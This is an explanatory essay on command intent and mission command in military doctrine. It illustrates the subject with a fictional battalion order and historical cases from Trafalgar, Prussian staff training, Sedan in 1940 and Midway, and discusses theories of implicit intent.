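# Command intent in military doctrine: what orders leave unsaid, and why the orders alone cannot supply it

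## What is command intent, and why do orders state it?

Command intent is everything a military commander wants from an operation, including the result, the reason for wanting it, and many expectations about how the force will behave. Commanders put some of this into words and leave the rest unsaid, trusting that the people who receive their orders share enough training and outlook to fill it in. In many Western armies, an order contains a short passage, often a single paragraph, in which the commander states the operation's purpose and what the situation should look like when it is over. Military manuals call this passage the "commander's intent". The plainer name "intent statement" distinguishes it from the full intent it summarises.

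The intent statement is part of mission command, in which the commander states what to achieve and why, and lets subordinates decide how. Its opposite, detailed command, prescribes how to do a task and allows little deviation. Modern mission command descends from the Prussian and German tradition of *Auftragstaktik*, and most Western forces now say they follow it.

### The parts of an order

Orders travel down a chain of command. A brigade of several thousand soldiers consists of battalions of several hundred, a battalion of companies of one or two hundred, and a company of platoons of about thirty. The brigade commander gives an order to the battalion commanders, who each work out a plan and write a new order for their companies. This continues down to the sergeant who tells a handful of soldiers where to take cover. Every commander breaks one task into several smaller ones, and the original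 purpose can be lost at each step.

The U.S. Army's *Mission Command* (2019) sets out the standard American format for orders, which has five paragraphs: situation, mission, execution, sustainment, and command and signal. The intent statement comes at the start of the execution paragraph. The example below is fictional and much shorter than a real order, which would come with maps and annexes. In it, a battalion commander addresses three companies on the evening before an attack.

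| Line of the order | What the line does |
|---|---|
| 1. Situation. An enemy company holds the town of Harn and the road bridge over the River Arle. Enemy tanks to the north could reach the river by noon. | Describes the enemy and the time available. |
| The brigade commander intends to cut the highway at Tolm before the enemy can withdraw along it. | Passes on the intent of the commander two levels above the companies. |
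| 2. Mission. The battalion seizes the Harn bridge by 0600 tomorrow in order to let the brigade cross the Arle. | Gives who, what, where, when and why in one sentence. |
| 3. Execution. Intent, purpose: The brigade has to be on the highway before the enemy gets away. We are here to save it time at the river. | Opens the intent statement with the broader purpose behind the mission. |
| Intent, key tasks: Keep the enemy from destroying the bridge, so that the brigade need not wait for engineers. Take the ridge north of the river, so that nobody can fire down on the crossing. | Names what the battalion as a whole must do, with a reason for each item. Assigns nothing to any one company. |
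| Intent, end state: We hold a crossing that will carry the brigade's vehicles, the ridge is ours, and we are ready to meet tanks. | Lists the conditions the commander wants to exist when the operation is over. |
| Concept of operations: A Company attacks the town from the south. B Company crosses upstream by boat and comes at the bridge from behind. C Company follows and takes the ridge. | Lays out the plan and how its parts fit together. |
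| Task to B Company: Seize the north end of the bridge by 0530 in order to prevent its demolition. | Gives one subordinate a task and its purpose. Leaves the landing place and the route to that subordinate. |
| Coordinating instruction: No artillery fire within 200 metres of the bridge. | Binds all the companies at once. |
| 4. Sustainment. Wounded go to the aid post at Mill Farm. | Covers supply, transport and medical care. |
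| 5. Command and signal. I will be with A Company. If I am hit, the commander of B Company takes over. | Fixes where the commander will be, who succeeds, and (in a full order) how to communicate. |

Under U.S. Army rules, the purpose line of an intent statement should explain the operation's broader purpose in relation to what the higher commander wants, rather than repeat the "why" of the mission. Here the mission's "why" is the river crossing, and the broader purpose is the highway.

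Commanders have long written this part of the order themselves. The British field marshal William Slim, whom the U.S. Army quotes on the point, recalled that dozens of operation orders went out in his name during the Second World War, but that he wrote only the paragraph on his intention. American and Australian doctrine still asks commanders to prepare the statement personally and, where possible, to deliver it face to face, so that listeners can ask about anything they don't understand.

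### Where the definitions differ

The U.S. Army takes its definition from the joint doctrine that all the U.S. services share. The intent statement briefly and plainly describes the operation's purpose and the military end state the commander wants. It should help subordinates achieve the commander's desired result without further orders, even when events depart from the plan. Commanders choose the format and may add key tasks.

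The American definition of intent has two elements, while the Australian Defence Force's *Command* (2024) has three: purpose, method and end state. Commanders add resources and constraints when necessary.

On paper, the two forces disagree about whether the intent statement should include method. The disagreement looks serious because the whole point of the statement is to free subordinates from a prescribed method. An older American teaching text, *Military Decision Making Process*, excluded method from the intent statement on the ground that the method is the concept of operations, which has its own place in the order.

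But the Australians use "method" narrowly, to mean the significant activities that the force as a whole must perform to reach the end state. The method is meant to keep subordinates focused on what they have to accomplish once the plan no longer applies, and it is expressly not a summary of the concept of operations. The U.S. Army defines key tasks in almost the same words. In the specimen, taking the ridge would be a key task in an American order and part of the method in an Australian one, while B Company's boats would belong to neither.

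So the difference is mostly, but not entirely, one of labels. The Australian Defence Force also describes method as how the commander intends to achieve the end state, then says two sentences later that the point is what to accomplish rather than how. An officer who followed only the first statement could write much of the plan into the intent. The American version has a better safeguard because commanders must give a purpose for each key task, so a company commander who knows why a ridge matters can tell when it no longer does.

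Britain publishes NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine* with national additions, which take precedence where terms or processes differ. Both British and NATO doctrine define mission command partly in terms of intent. The UK Ministry of Defence's *UK Defence Doctrine* (2022) bases mission command on commanders expressing their intent clearly and on subordinates being free to act to achieve it. NATO's definition, as *The Impact Of Artificial Intelligence On The Military Decision-Making Process And Mission Command* quotes it, calls for "centralised, clear intent with decentralised execution" and for a style that describes the "what". This principle concerns command in general and leaves open whether an intent statement may include a line on method.

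The American and Australian definitions of mission command differ mainly in how much room they leave for its alternative, detailed command. The U.S. Army defines mission command as its approach to command and control that "empowers subordinate decision making and ...". The last four words allow for more detailed command in some situations. The Australian Defence Force gave up on a single approach in 2024. It now describes a spectrum from mission command to prescriptive command, its term for detailed command, and declares a bias towards mission command.

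The American manual, ADP 6-0, is now more than seven years old but appears to be still in force. The Army published it in August 2019, as Stenson and Crisco (2019) reported in *Combined Arms Center launches new mission command doctrine*. One aim was to stop officers using "mission command" for a philosophy, a staff function and a set of computer systems all at once. Matei and Reed (2025), in *Mission Command's Asymmetric Advantage Through AI-Driven Data Management*, published by the Army War College in December 2025, treat the manual as current US doctrine. The evidence for the months since then is thinner, and is only that no successor has surfaced.

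### Why commanders state their intent

Suppose B Company's commander crosses the Arle at five in the morning and then hears the bridge blow up. The company's task is now impossible, and so is the battalion's mission, which names that bridge. The radio is dead. The map shows a second bridge two kilometres downstream.

Given only the task, the commander might reasonably halt and wait for instructions. But the intent statement defines the end state as a crossing that will carry the brigade's vehicles, and the purpose as saving the brigade time. Any bridge that meets both requirements will serve, so B Company goes downstream.

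The U.S. Army bases its case for mission command on situations that plans don't anticipate. The enemy may act unexpectedly, a route may turn out to be impassable, or a unit may use up its supplies faster than planned. No plan covers every possibility, and no one person has enough knowledge or time to make every important decision in a battle. The subordinate on the spot often has a better view of the situation than the commander.

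Asking for new orders takes time even when the radio works. Under detailed command, as the Australian Defence Force describes it, information has to travel to the top of the chain and decisions have to travel back down, and an opening in the enemy's line may not last that long. Headquarters may also be getting harder to reach. A 2026 US Army doctrine note, described in a video from the US military's media service, DVIDS, treats the large, static command post as a liability on battlefields full of sensors and long-range precision weapons. The note offers a framework for splitting it into small, mobile, dispersed nodes that manage their signature. That should help headquarters survive, but a commander who moves often and transmits little will sometimes be unreachable.

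The Australian rules for a subordinate in B Company's position are unusually explicit. A subordinate who has time should report the new situation and recommend a course of action, so that the commander can work out what it means for everyone else. If the commander is out of reach or the opportunity is about to vanish, the subordinate should depart from the plan and report as soon as possible. A subordinate who is unsure which case applies should act, provided the action falls within the commander's intent. The Australian Defence Force makes this a duty, not merely a permission, and wants inaction to draw harsher censure than an error of judgement made in good faith.

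Initiative alone is not enough, however. B Company could show initiative by chasing a retreating enemy platoon into the hills, but the battalion commander needs the company to make the choice the commander would make if he or she knew what the company now knows. The U.S. Army therefore treats the intent statement as both permission for subordinates to use their initiative and a limit on it. The Australian Defence Force asks subordinates to consider, before they act, whether the benefits outweigh the risk of disrupting coordination across the wider operation and whether the action will further the higher commander's intent.

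The freedom this leaves subordinates depends on the operation. The U.S. Army lists river crossings among the operations that may call for tighter central control, because many units must act in close sequence. Even there, it expects subordinates to use initiative once existing orders no longer make sense.

### Two levels up

The specimen order contains a line about the brigade commander, who is two levels above B Company. This follows the rule that, in the U.S. Army's words, each commander's intent "nests within the commander's intent two levels up", and subordinates should understand intent at that level.

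The Army's stated reason is unity of effort, which the bridge example illustrates. Suppose the road from the second bridge runs west, away from Tolm, through thirty kilometres of forest. B Company could seize that bridge and fully meet the battalion's end state, since it would hold a crossing that carries vehicles, but this would do the brigade very little good. The battalion wants a crossing only because the brigade wants the highway, and a subordinate who knows this can tell when a crossing is no longer worth pursuing. A superior's aim is usually a means to a higher commander's aim, and subordinates need to know that higher aim when the means fails.

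Knowing the brigade commander's intent also has more mundane advantages. B Company and a company from a neighbouring battalion have different battalion commanders but the same brigade commander, so the brigade's intent is the lowest-level intent they share. And if B Company's battalion commander is killed or wounded, the company commander takes over the battalion and immediately answers to the brigade.

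The rule also applies downwards. The U.S. Army wants soldiers two echelons below the commander to remember the intent easily and understand it clearly, even without the order in front of them. A battalion commander is therefore writing for platoon leaders, who may be young, tired and frightened, so the statement needs to be short. An American intent statement longer than a brief paragraph is probably too long, though the Australians allow a few brief paragraphs.

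Yet the same few sentences have to guide people through situations that nobody foresaw. Suppose that this time the downstream road does lead straight to Tolm. If B Company turns towards Tolm, A Company will go on fighting in the town, expecting help from behind the enemy that is no longer coming. The intent statement does not mention A Company. It also leaves out how many casualties are acceptable to save the brigade an hour, whether a bridge that bears trucks but not tanks will do, and what to do about the families sheltering beneath it. The battalion commander has views on all of this and would be furious at a bad guess. Adding sentences would cover only the cases the commander had thought of, and fewer people would remember the longer statement. B Company's commander has to get the remaining guidance from outside the intent statement.

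## How did armies learn to leave so much out of their orders?

Subordinates learn most of that guidance through schooling and practice, long before they receive the order. A commander with a few dozen subordinates can sometimes provide it in a few weeks of conversation, but whole armies have needed decades to teach it.

### Nelson and his captains

In the autumn of 1805, the British admiral Horatio Nelson commanded the fleet watching a French and Spanish force in the port of Cadiz. He had a few weeks to prepare his captains. Admirals of his day could direct very little once a battle began, because they signalled with flags, which gun smoke soon hid. So when Nelson joined the fleet at the end of September, he had his captains to dinner and took them through his plan. He had probably been considering it for some time, since Royal Museums Greenwich's *Sketch of the Battle of Trafalgar's plan*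 links a rough drawing of the attack to his leave in August or September.

On 9 October Nelson set out the plan in a memorandum, printed in *Letters and Dispatches of Horatio Nelson*. Fleets normally formed a single line before fighting, and he thought that with forty ships this would waste the day. His fleet would instead fight in its sailing order of two lines, with a squadron of fast ships to reinforce either one. Cuthbert Collingwood, his second-in-command, would take one line through the enemy's about twelve ships from the rear. Nelson would break through near the centre, where he expected to find the enemy commander. He meant to win before the ships at the head of the enemy line could turn back.

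In the memorandum, Nelson left the rest to Collingwood and the captains. Collingwood would have "the entire direction of his Line" once he knew Nelson's intentions. In a covering letter, Nelson told him that the plan was meant to put him at ease about those intentions and give full scope to his judgement. For captains who could not see or understand a signal, Nelson wrote that "no Captain can do very wrong" by placing his ship alongside an enemy's. He could leave out how to get alongside, and when to leave a beaten ship for a fresh one, because he was writing to experienced seamen who already knew.

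The battle took place on 21 October, off Cape Trafalgar. According to *Implicit Communications*, a magazine article by Harrop, a US Marine captain, Nelson made only three general signals after the action began. One was the message that England expected every man to do his duty, and another was an order to prepare to anchor at the end of the day. Only the third, to engage the enemy more closely, concerned the fighting itself, and the captains had already read as much in the memorandum. Nelson's fleet won the battle even though he lay dying below decks for much of it.

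Nelson had planned for 40 British ships against 46, but on the day 27 met 33, so he formed no separate fast squadron. He had also allowed for smaller fleets. In a marginal note reproduced in WTJ's *Nelson's Letters and Dispatches*, he told his officers to cut off proportionally fewer ships in that case, and to keep the attackers a quarter stronger than the ships they cut off. George Hope, captain of the *Defence*, later wrote on his signed copy that the attack had been "agreeable to these Instructions". Hope was unlikely to criticize a dead hero, but he had been at the battle and had the text in front of him when he wrote this.

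Nelson said little during the battle, but he had already talked a good deal with his officers and given them a fairly detailed document. An army commander with a hundred thousand men has too many officers to talk with each of them in person.

### Prussia trains its officers to need less

In October 1806 Napoleon wrecked the Prussian army at Jena and Auerstedt in a single day. The reformers who rebuilt it, led by Gerhard von Scharnhorst, wanted officers chosen for their education as well as their birth, and in 1810 they opened a war school in Berlin. Its best graduates joined the General Staff, a body of officers who trained together before serving alongside commanders throughout the army. A staff officer writing an order could increasingly assume that the officer reading it had taken the same lessons.

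There is some dispute about how far back the German habit of leaving the method to subordinates goes. The Strategy Bridge's *The Language of Mission Command and the Necessity of an Historical Approach* traces it to the seventeenth century, before the kingdom of Prussia existed, and credits Helmuth von Moltke with first describing it as a system in 1858. Moltke, then acting chief of the General Staff, watched its annual war games and was appalled at how long and detailed the players' orders were.

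In a war game of this kind, officers commanded opposing forces on a map, wrote the orders they would have sent, and then heard a senior officer's criticism. On a staff ride they did much the same on real ground. Officers who had done this for years knew which solutions their seniors admired, which mistakes their seniors mocked, and how long a corps took to march down one road, so their orders didn't have to include any of this.

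In his 1869 instructions for senior commanders, Moltke made it a rule that an order should contain only what subordinates could not decide for themselves in pursuing its purpose. The right length for an order therefore depends on how much its reader can work out.

An order to protect a regiment's left flank doesn't have to specify which hill to occupy, and it still applies if the regiment moves. But it only works if the battalion commander who receives it knows how to choose a hill.

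Moltke expected such changes. Late in life he wrote in a letter that a plan of campaign changes after the first major clash with the enemy, and that nobody can improvise a general staff when war breaks out. Together, these remarks explain why he cared so much about peacetime training. Commanders would have to depart from the plan, and they could do so sensibly only if they had already prepared.

He also made the army's units alike. *The Case of the Prussian General Staff* describes how Prussian divisions had the same structure, training and equipment, down to the number of spoons and cooking pots. An officer who moved from one division to another knew at once what the new one could do, so people had much less to explain to each other.

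### From the General Staff to the infantry

Until 1888, the method was used mostly by senior commanders and their staffs. That year's German infantry manual extended it to the rest of the army. *The Auftragstaktik Problem* reports that the idea still met resistance but was a permanent part of officer and General Staff training by 1914.

The resistance arose because modern rifles had forced infantry to spread out, and officers disagreed about how to control soldiers they could no longer see. Samuels (2012), in *Understanding Command Approaches*, traces the first descriptions of *Auftragstaktik* and its rival, *Befehlstaktik*, to these debates. *Befehlstaktik* was a strict form of detailed command that relied on the commander's wider view. Its supporters had a reasonable concern, since a captain who sees only one field may make an intelligent choice that ruins a neighboring unit's attack.

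The regulations compromised by tying the amount of detail in an order to how quickly things might change. In his work on directive command in the German General Staff, Samuels quotes a rule that warns against detailed instructions whenever circumstances may have changed before anyone can carry them out. In those cases the commander should give his general views and leave the method open. A later set of infantry regulations recommended starting a battle with a brief spoken order to get the troops moving in the right direction, and adding further directions afterwards. Commanders who gave such short orders had to rely on everyone having learned the same drill.

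The German army's 1933 manual, *Truppenführung* ("command of troops"), kept Moltke's principle almost unchanged. An order should contain everything subordinates need to carry out their task independently, and nothing more. Conditions for this were unusually good because the Treaty of Versailles had limited Germany to a small professional army, whose roughly 4,000 officers had spent years training together. They had enough in common that their orders could leave much unsaid. Hitler then expanded the army, and by 1939 it had about 25,000 active officers.

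### Guderian at Sedan

In May 1940 General Heinz Guderian commanded XIX Panzer Corps, whose three tank divisions led the German attack on France. They were to pass through the wooded hills of the Ardennes, cross the River Meuse at Sedan, and make for the English Channel. They reached the river in under three days and the coast within about ten. The campaign is probably the most admired example of *Auftragstaktik*, and it shows fairly precisely what the Germans left out of their orders and what they kept in.

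*Command Concepts* (Builder, Bankes and Nordin, 1999), a study for the American research institute RAND, used the campaign to test a theory that command depends above all on the commander's vision of the operation. Its summary says that Guderian had no clearly expressed concept of this kind and relied on doctrine and training instead, but its chapter on the battle calls the advance to the Meuse a textbook case of a "well-articulated" concept. The study also says that Guderian rarely needed to talk to his division commanders during operations, a few pages after quoting an account in which he spends the whole morning of the crossing visiting all three.

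Their chapter is closer to the evidence, at least as far as the Meuse. The corps had an operations order from March and had spent months rehearsing. Its engineers practised on stretches of the Moselle that resembled the Meuse, while its staff played through the crossing on maps. But the written concept that Builder and colleagues print for Guderian is their own reconstruction, "idealized with hindsight", so it is not evidence of what he told anyone at the time.

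A favourite story about Sedan, that the staff reissued the orders from an earlier map exercise with new times, is mostly true. On the evening of 12 May, Guderian's superior, General Ewald von Kleist, ordered him to cross the river at four o'clock the next afternoon. Guderian's chief of staff, Walther Nehring, saw that the plan almost matched a war game the corps had played that spring, and reused its order. Hermann Balck, who led a regiment across, remembered an even shorter order, to repeat "War Game Koblenz", with the hour of attack.

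The records, however, show that Nehring's staff worked through the night on a full written order. Besides the dates and times, they had to add new information and changes agreed with Kleist's headquarters. The order went out at 8.15 in the morning, less than eight hours before the attack. Balck may have received it as the single line he described, or he may have simplified the story in telling it. Either way, because of the exercise, the staff didn't have to invent a plan overnight and the divisions didn't have to learn one that morning.

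Training also covered gaps that nobody had foreseen. Balck's rubber boats arrived at the river without the engineers who should have operated them, because someone had forgotten to tell the engineers where to go. The commander of another engineer unit refused to help, saying his men were assault engineers, not boatmen. But Balck had trained his own infantry to handle the boats, so they paddled themselves across. By midnight they were several kilometres beyond the river.

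Some German orders were still detailed. To get more than 40,000 vehicles through the Ardennes on four roads, Kleist's staff issued rigid timetables, made the roads one-way, gave code words to the units allowed on them, and had a white K painted on every vehicle. A driver could not work out from a shared outlook which road was free at three in the morning. The Germans left out what a trained officer could judge on the spot but wrote down what required everyone to do the same thing, much as the U.S. Army still tightens control for river crossings.

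Guderian crossed the Meuse himself that evening and joined Balck's regiment instead of simply trusting his subordinates and waiting. Samuels distinguishes this style, in which the commander goes to the decisive point and intervenes, from mission command proper. A general who expects to be with his leading troops can leave questions open in his orders because he will be there to answer them.

Guderian's superiors shared his thinking much less consistently. Kleist had ordered the main effort to fall west of a canal that joins the Meuse near Sedan. Guderian put his divisions east of it, and Kleist gave way because moving them would have taken a day. The two also disagreed about air support. Guderian wanted aircraft to work steadily through selected targets, while Kleist had arranged a massed bombardment of whole areas. The air commander followed the plan already worked out with Guderian instead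 of the later order from above, and explained afterwards that there had been no time to change the plan.

After the crossing, Kleist told Guderian to halt and secure the bridgehead, and Guderian argued until he got permission to go on. The army group's written mission for Kleist's force had already named the Channel coast as the next destination after the Meuse, although Builder and colleagues treat the drive there as Guderian's improvisation. Both generals knew the destination but disagreed about how much risk to take on the way, which the order did not mention and their common training had not settled.

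The other two divisions had prepared for the same crossing, but they suffered badly at the river, partly because the corps had concentrated its heavy artillery behind Balck's division. The Marine Corps Association's *Guderian and Synchronization* argues that the crossing does not fit the model of a neatly synchronised operation. Preparation let some units recover when the plan failed, but it could not make up for a lack of artillery.

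### Was the German army really this good?

In Poland in the autumn of 1939, German commanders found a lack of initiative among junior and middle-ranking officers, and Guderian once had to step in at company level to keep an attack moving. The army had expanded rapidly, and many of its officers had never had the long schooling. The high command spent the winter trying to reteach a tradition of initiative that was more than a century old. It built courses around cases of officers who had failed to act in Poland, and taught that failing to show initiative amounted to disobeying an order. On 28 April 1940 an army group commander was still complaining of overcautious leadership.

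Practice also varied in earlier periods. Samuels thinks the German army generally preferred to leave decisions to subordinates, but he notes that Alfred von Schlieffen insisted on rigid obedience to orders in the 1890s, and counts this as an exception that proves the rule. It is a large exception, since Schlieffen ran the General Staff for nearly fifteen years. Samuels also complains that most articles published from the mid-1980s onwards in praise of the German approach tended towards an unproven view and rarely considered alternatives.

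The sources tend to give a flattering picture of German command because they rely on the generals' own accounts. Balck's one-line order comes from his memoirs, and *Command Concepts* bases its version of the quarrel with Kleist on what Guderian told the British writer Basil Liddell Hart after the war. Generals seldom describe themselves as having obeyed too readily. Admirers also tend to say little about 1914, when the independence of German subordinates helped cause a campaign to fail, or about the criminal aims the same skills served under Hitler.

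Still, the sceptical case can go too far. Pöhlmann, in *Hitler's Commander General Heinz Guderian and the Evolution of German Armoured Forces*, points out that in 1939 and 1940 the German army had neither more tanks than its enemies nor better ones, so its success must owe a good deal to how it used them. The record supports the view that common training let German officers manage with short orders, but gives much less support to the idea that all of them always could.

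### The American adoption

The U.S. Army has imported the German idea at least twice. In the history *Commander's Intent*, Patterson, a serving American officer, traces the first import to the 1870s, when American generals went to Europe to study how Prussia had won its victories. The main go-between was Eben Swift, an instructor at the Army's school at Fort Leavenworth, Kansas, who illustrated German ideas with examples from the American Civil War and devised the five-paragraph order that the Army still uses. In the Army's first formal doctrine, published in 1905, the second paragraph of that order was headed "Intentions of the Commanding Officer".

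In 1906 Swift wrote that only the commander's staff needed to know his future intentions. Staff officers posted around the battlefield would adjust orders in his name as things changed. After the First World War, the standard American textbook on orders called for every subordinate to understand the whole plan in general terms.

When the US Army first borrowed from German doctrine, it also adopted some of the training. Before 1914, students at Leavenworth used maps to solve tactical problems from German textbooks and wrote many practice orders. Many of these students later served as senior officers in the world wars. In the Second World War, Major General John Wood commanded the 4th Armored Division with brief orders that stated the mission, then visited his subordinates to make sure they had understood him.

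In Vietnam this largely disappeared. Fights rarely involved more than a company, and the battalion commander could direct the company by radio from a helicopter overhead. Sometimes the brigade and division commanders were up there too. Soldiers called the result the "Big Squad Leader in the Sky". Patterson suggests that officers had explained their intentions because they couldn't be everywhere, and stopped when it seemed that they could. He admits he has no direct evidence for this, but it fits the cases of Moltke and Nelson, who both left things out partly because they had no means of adding them later.

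The Army imported the idea of commander's intent from Germany a second time while rebuilding after Vietnam. Huba Wass de Czege, the lieutenant colonel who led the writing of its 1982 operations manual, took his account of intent from the German army doctrine of the time. He had not read Swift, and the Army had forgotten the idea since first borrowing it some eighty years earlier. The published 1982 manual left out his fuller definition and mentioned intent only in a section on mission orders, but the 1986 edition included a nearly identical definition.

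Officers soon complained. Some thought their colleagues had never grasped the theory behind the new manuals, and others saw generals supervising as closely as before. Ryan notes in *Initiative and Intent* that from 1982 onwards the profession kept arguing about what the intent statement should contain. A better statement is not enough on its own because, as he points out, subordinates also learn what a commander would want from shared training, rehearsals and informal conversation, and commanders must delegate authority before anyone can use it.

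Samuels argues more broadly that when English-speaking armies adopted the German ideas, they often reduced them to mechanical lists of dos and don'ts, cut off from the human circumstances that had made them work. Many officers saw mission command as just another management concept, and the doctrine appeared to allow enough exceptions that they could carry on as before. The Strategy Bridge similarly expects the approach to fail in the U.S. Army unless the institution embraces it.

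This evidence is mostly testimony from officers and historians, and nobody has measured how much of the culture came with the text. The Army's victory in the 1991 Gulf War, fought under the new doctrine, is weak evidence that Americans had learned to leave things unsaid. Builder and colleagues credit the American commander, Norman Schwarzkopf, with a detailed and clearly expressed concept, and he had months to prepare it. A force whose members had barely met would be a harder test. Wartime armies are often like this because casualties and replacements break up the groups that trained together. Ryan cites the American military writer S. L. A. Marshall's warning that soldiers in such an army cannot rely on drilled responses. Their commanders have to state what the drill would otherwise have taught.

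## What does implicit intent consist of?

To put into words what drill would otherwise have taught, a commander needs to know what that teaching includes. Two Canadian defence scientists, Ross Pigeau and Carol McCann, have made the fullest attempt to describe it. In the mid-1990s they spent a year talking to commanders from all three services, because most research on command seemed to be about better computers and radios. In the foreword to Stouffer and Farley's *Command Intent* (2008), they recall that the commanders liked their equipment but thought it mattered less to a mission than leadership, trust and teamwork.

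Armed forces call directing their people "command and control". Pigeau and McCann, in *Re-conceptualizing Command and Control* (2002), complained that the official definitions were circular, since NATO used each word to explain the other. They define the combined term as "the establishment of common intent to achieve co-ordinated action". Common intent is the explicit and implicit intent that the people in an operation share. They use "intent" to mean an aim and everything it implies.

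Farrell (2004), in *Measuring Common Intent during Effects Based Planning*, gives the example of a commander who orders a staff to capture a hill. One officer takes this to mean with as little damage as possible, and another takes it to mean using only aircraft. Farrell describes the expectations of the people who receive the order, whereas Pigeau and McCann often use "implicit intent" to mean what the commander leaves unsaid and assumes they understand. Both sides have unspoken expectations, which help only where they match.

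### The intent pyramid

Pigeau and McCann's chapter *Redefining Command and Control* (2000) depicts intent as a pyramid, with explicit intent at the tip and three layers of implicit intent below it. The examples here again use the fictional attack on the bridge at Harn.

| Layer, from the top | What it contains | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit intent | Orders, and the questions and answers about them | B Company must seize the north end of the bridge by 0530 to prevent its demolition. |
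| Personal expectations | What people have learned from their own experience and from each other's habits | The battalion commander wants bad news at once, even if it is incomplete. B Company's commander once saw an officer get into trouble for waiting to be sure. |
| Military expectations | Doctrine, training, tradition and professional ethos | A company that takes a bridge searches it for explosives and prepares for a counter-attack. |
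| Cultural expectations | Social norms, moral values and ideas about the national interest | The company does not use the families sheltering under the bridge as a shield. |

Each layer rests on a wider one, and Pigeau and McCann use width to represent influence. Explicit intent is the most visible part but, being the narrowest, the least influential. They expect the lowest layers to be the hardest to change. Conflict between a person's layers causes stress. A lieutenant might experience this after learning at officer school to seize any opening, then joining a company whose commander punishes every mistake.

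Much of implicit intent works by ruling out options. In a later chapter, in *The Operational Art* (2006), Pigeau and McCann describe the possible ways of carrying out a mission as an infinite space. Law, professional standards and ethics exclude most of it. The commander's stated intent then indicates where in the remaining space a solution probably lies, and subordinates search there themselves.

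Commanders can leave part of their intent unsaid only if subordinates know the limits on what they may do. Otherwise the commander also has to tell them what not to do, and unacceptable actions greatly outnumber acceptable ones. The danger is greatest when the order comes close to a limit. Soldiers told to deter looters by any means necessary could easily do something that neither the army nor the public would tolerate.

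### How people come to share it

Explicit intent spreads through dialogue, which for Pigeau and McCann includes written orders, maps and gestures as well as talk. Dialogue needs a common language and some means of communication, and a battalion can share a lot of explicit intent this way in an evening. B Company's commander, for example, can ask whether a bridge that carries only trucks would be enough.

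Implicit intent spreads mainly through socialization, in which people spend time together, watch what their superiors and peers do, and copy it. A lieutenant who sees the company commander eat last every day learns, without being told, that leaders put their soldiers first. Socialization takes far longer than giving an order, and it happens whether or not the commander wants it to. A commander who praises initiative in a speech but takes over at the first difficulty teaches subordinates to wait for orders.

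Pigeau and McCann adapted this scheme from the Japanese management scholar Ikujiro Nonaka, who had studied how organisations create knowledge. The scheme also includes two processes that connect the spoken and unspoken parts. Internalization turns an instruction into a habit, as when recruits are told to spread out under fire so often that they eventually do it without thinking. Externalization puts unspoken knowledge into words, as when a sergeant who cannot quite define good judgement tells a story about a platoon that lacked it.

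Because the unspoken part of intent takes so long to share, a newly assembled force has to talk more. Some evidence suggests that commanders act accordingly. The Swedish researcher Peder Beausang asked 12 Canadian and 12 Swedish senior officers with experience commanding coalitions to graph how much effort they put into making their intent clear over a twelve-month operation. Pigeau and McCann report that for most officers, the effort was high for the first four to six months and then fell considerably.

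They suggest that commanders relaxed as they grew confident that their subordinates understood them. That seems plausible, but the officers drew the graphs from memory, and the graphs show the commanders' effort rather than the subordinates' understanding. A mission that had become routine would produce much the same curve.

By 2006 Pigeau and McCann had also concluded that shared knowledge was not enough. Subordinates need a similar ability to reason, because someone can know exactly what the commander wants and still overlook something that matters to it, such as a second bridge downstream. They also need similar commitment. Factory workers who "work to rule" understand what their employer wants but slow production by doing only what the rules require. Pigeau and McCann call strong motivation dangerous when it is combined with little shared knowledge and weak reasoning, because such people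 will act energetically and may do almost anything.

Complete common intent would require a unit of clones of the commander. Pigeau and McCann consider this impossible, and also undesirable because the clones would all miss the same alternatives.

### Related ideas

Psychologists who study teams have a narrower concept, the shared mental model. A mental model is a simplified picture of how something works, used to predict what will happen next. Team members who share a picture of their task, their equipment and one another can anticipate what a colleague will need and provide it before being asked. Much of the early research came from a US Navy programme on decisions under stress in warship operations rooms. An operator there who knows what information the captain will want about an approaching aircraft can report it unprompted.

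This research adds a mechanism to the theory of common intent and considerable evidence that teams with matching models work better. But most of the evidence comes from small teams with a well-defined job and members of similar ability. Pigeau and McCann doubt that the finding extends to a coalition of several services and nations facing a problem outside anyone's model. The models in these studies also tend to describe procedures, but B Company's commander has to judge whether another bridge would serve the brigade's purpose, which no procedure covers.

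John Boyd, a retired US Air Force colonel whose briefings influenced American military thinking in the 1970s and 1980s, was more interested in speed. He described combat as a contest between opponents who each repeatedly observe, orient themselves, decide and act. The side that does this faster leaves the other responding to a situation that has already changed. People make sense of what they see during orientation, which Boyd thought depended on their heritage, culture and experience, much the same things as in the lower part of the pyramid. People with a similar orientation will read an event in the same way and can act together without stopping to discuss it. Boyd called this implicit communication, and he thought the secret of German command lay in what its officers did not need to tell each other.

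The U.S. Marine Corps (1996) takes Boyd's cycle as the starting point for its theory of command and aims to decide and act faster than an adversary in any conflict. For Boyd, speed is itself a reason to leave things unsaid, but he argued from history and did not measure how much time this saves.

Builder and colleagues began with the explicit part of intent. They asked what a commander would have to tell subordinates before a battle so that nobody needed to communicate during it. Their answer, the "command concept", contains more than the usual intent statement, including what the enemy is trying to do, what the fighting will probably be like, and which signs would show that the concept is wrong. Subordinates who know all this know to report anything that contradicts it. Builder and colleagues therefore treat heavy radio traffic during a battle as a sign that the concept has failed.

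To test the idea, they wrote an ideal concept for each of six modern battles. An ideal concept is a hypothetical statement that would have been enough for subordinates to do everything the battle actually required of them, without further communication from their superiors. It only has to be enough "under the doctrine, training, and common knowledge of the time", so it can leave out much of what subordinates already knew, as their best case shows.

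In June 1942 Admiral Chester Nimitz, who commanded the US Pacific Fleet from Hawaii, knew from intercepted messages that the Japanese were about to attack Midway. He sent three aircraft carriers under Admirals Frank Jack Fletcher and Raymond Spruance to wait northeast of the island. They kept radio silence, so they could receive Nimitz's messages but not answer them. He had distributed 86 copies of a detailed plan, and according to Builder and colleagues he needed to correct its execution only once, when a pilot mistook the Japanese invasion fleet for the main force. Spruance and Fletcher had already realised the pilot's report was wrong. The Americans sank four Japanese carriers and lost one of their own.

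Builder and colleagues reduce the ideal concept for Midway to thirteen short points. They include the expected date and direction of the attack, the main target (the Japanese carriers), and an instruction for the American carriers to stay silent until the enemy finds them. None of the points covers how to search an ocean for a fleet or land an aircraft on a moving ship, so an army general could have memorised all thirteen and still not known how to carry them out.

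Spruance also had to use his own judgement. Nimitz had told the carrier commanders not to expose their ships to a superior force unless they could expect to do more damage than they suffered. That rule did not mention fighting at night. On the evening of 4 June, with the Japanese carriers destroyed or sinking, Spruance turned away to the east. He reasoned that the remaining Japanese ships were stronger than his, that their crews were very good at night fighting, and that he had too few destroyers to protect his carriers. The Japanese commander, Admiral Isoroku Yamamoto, was hoping for a night battle.

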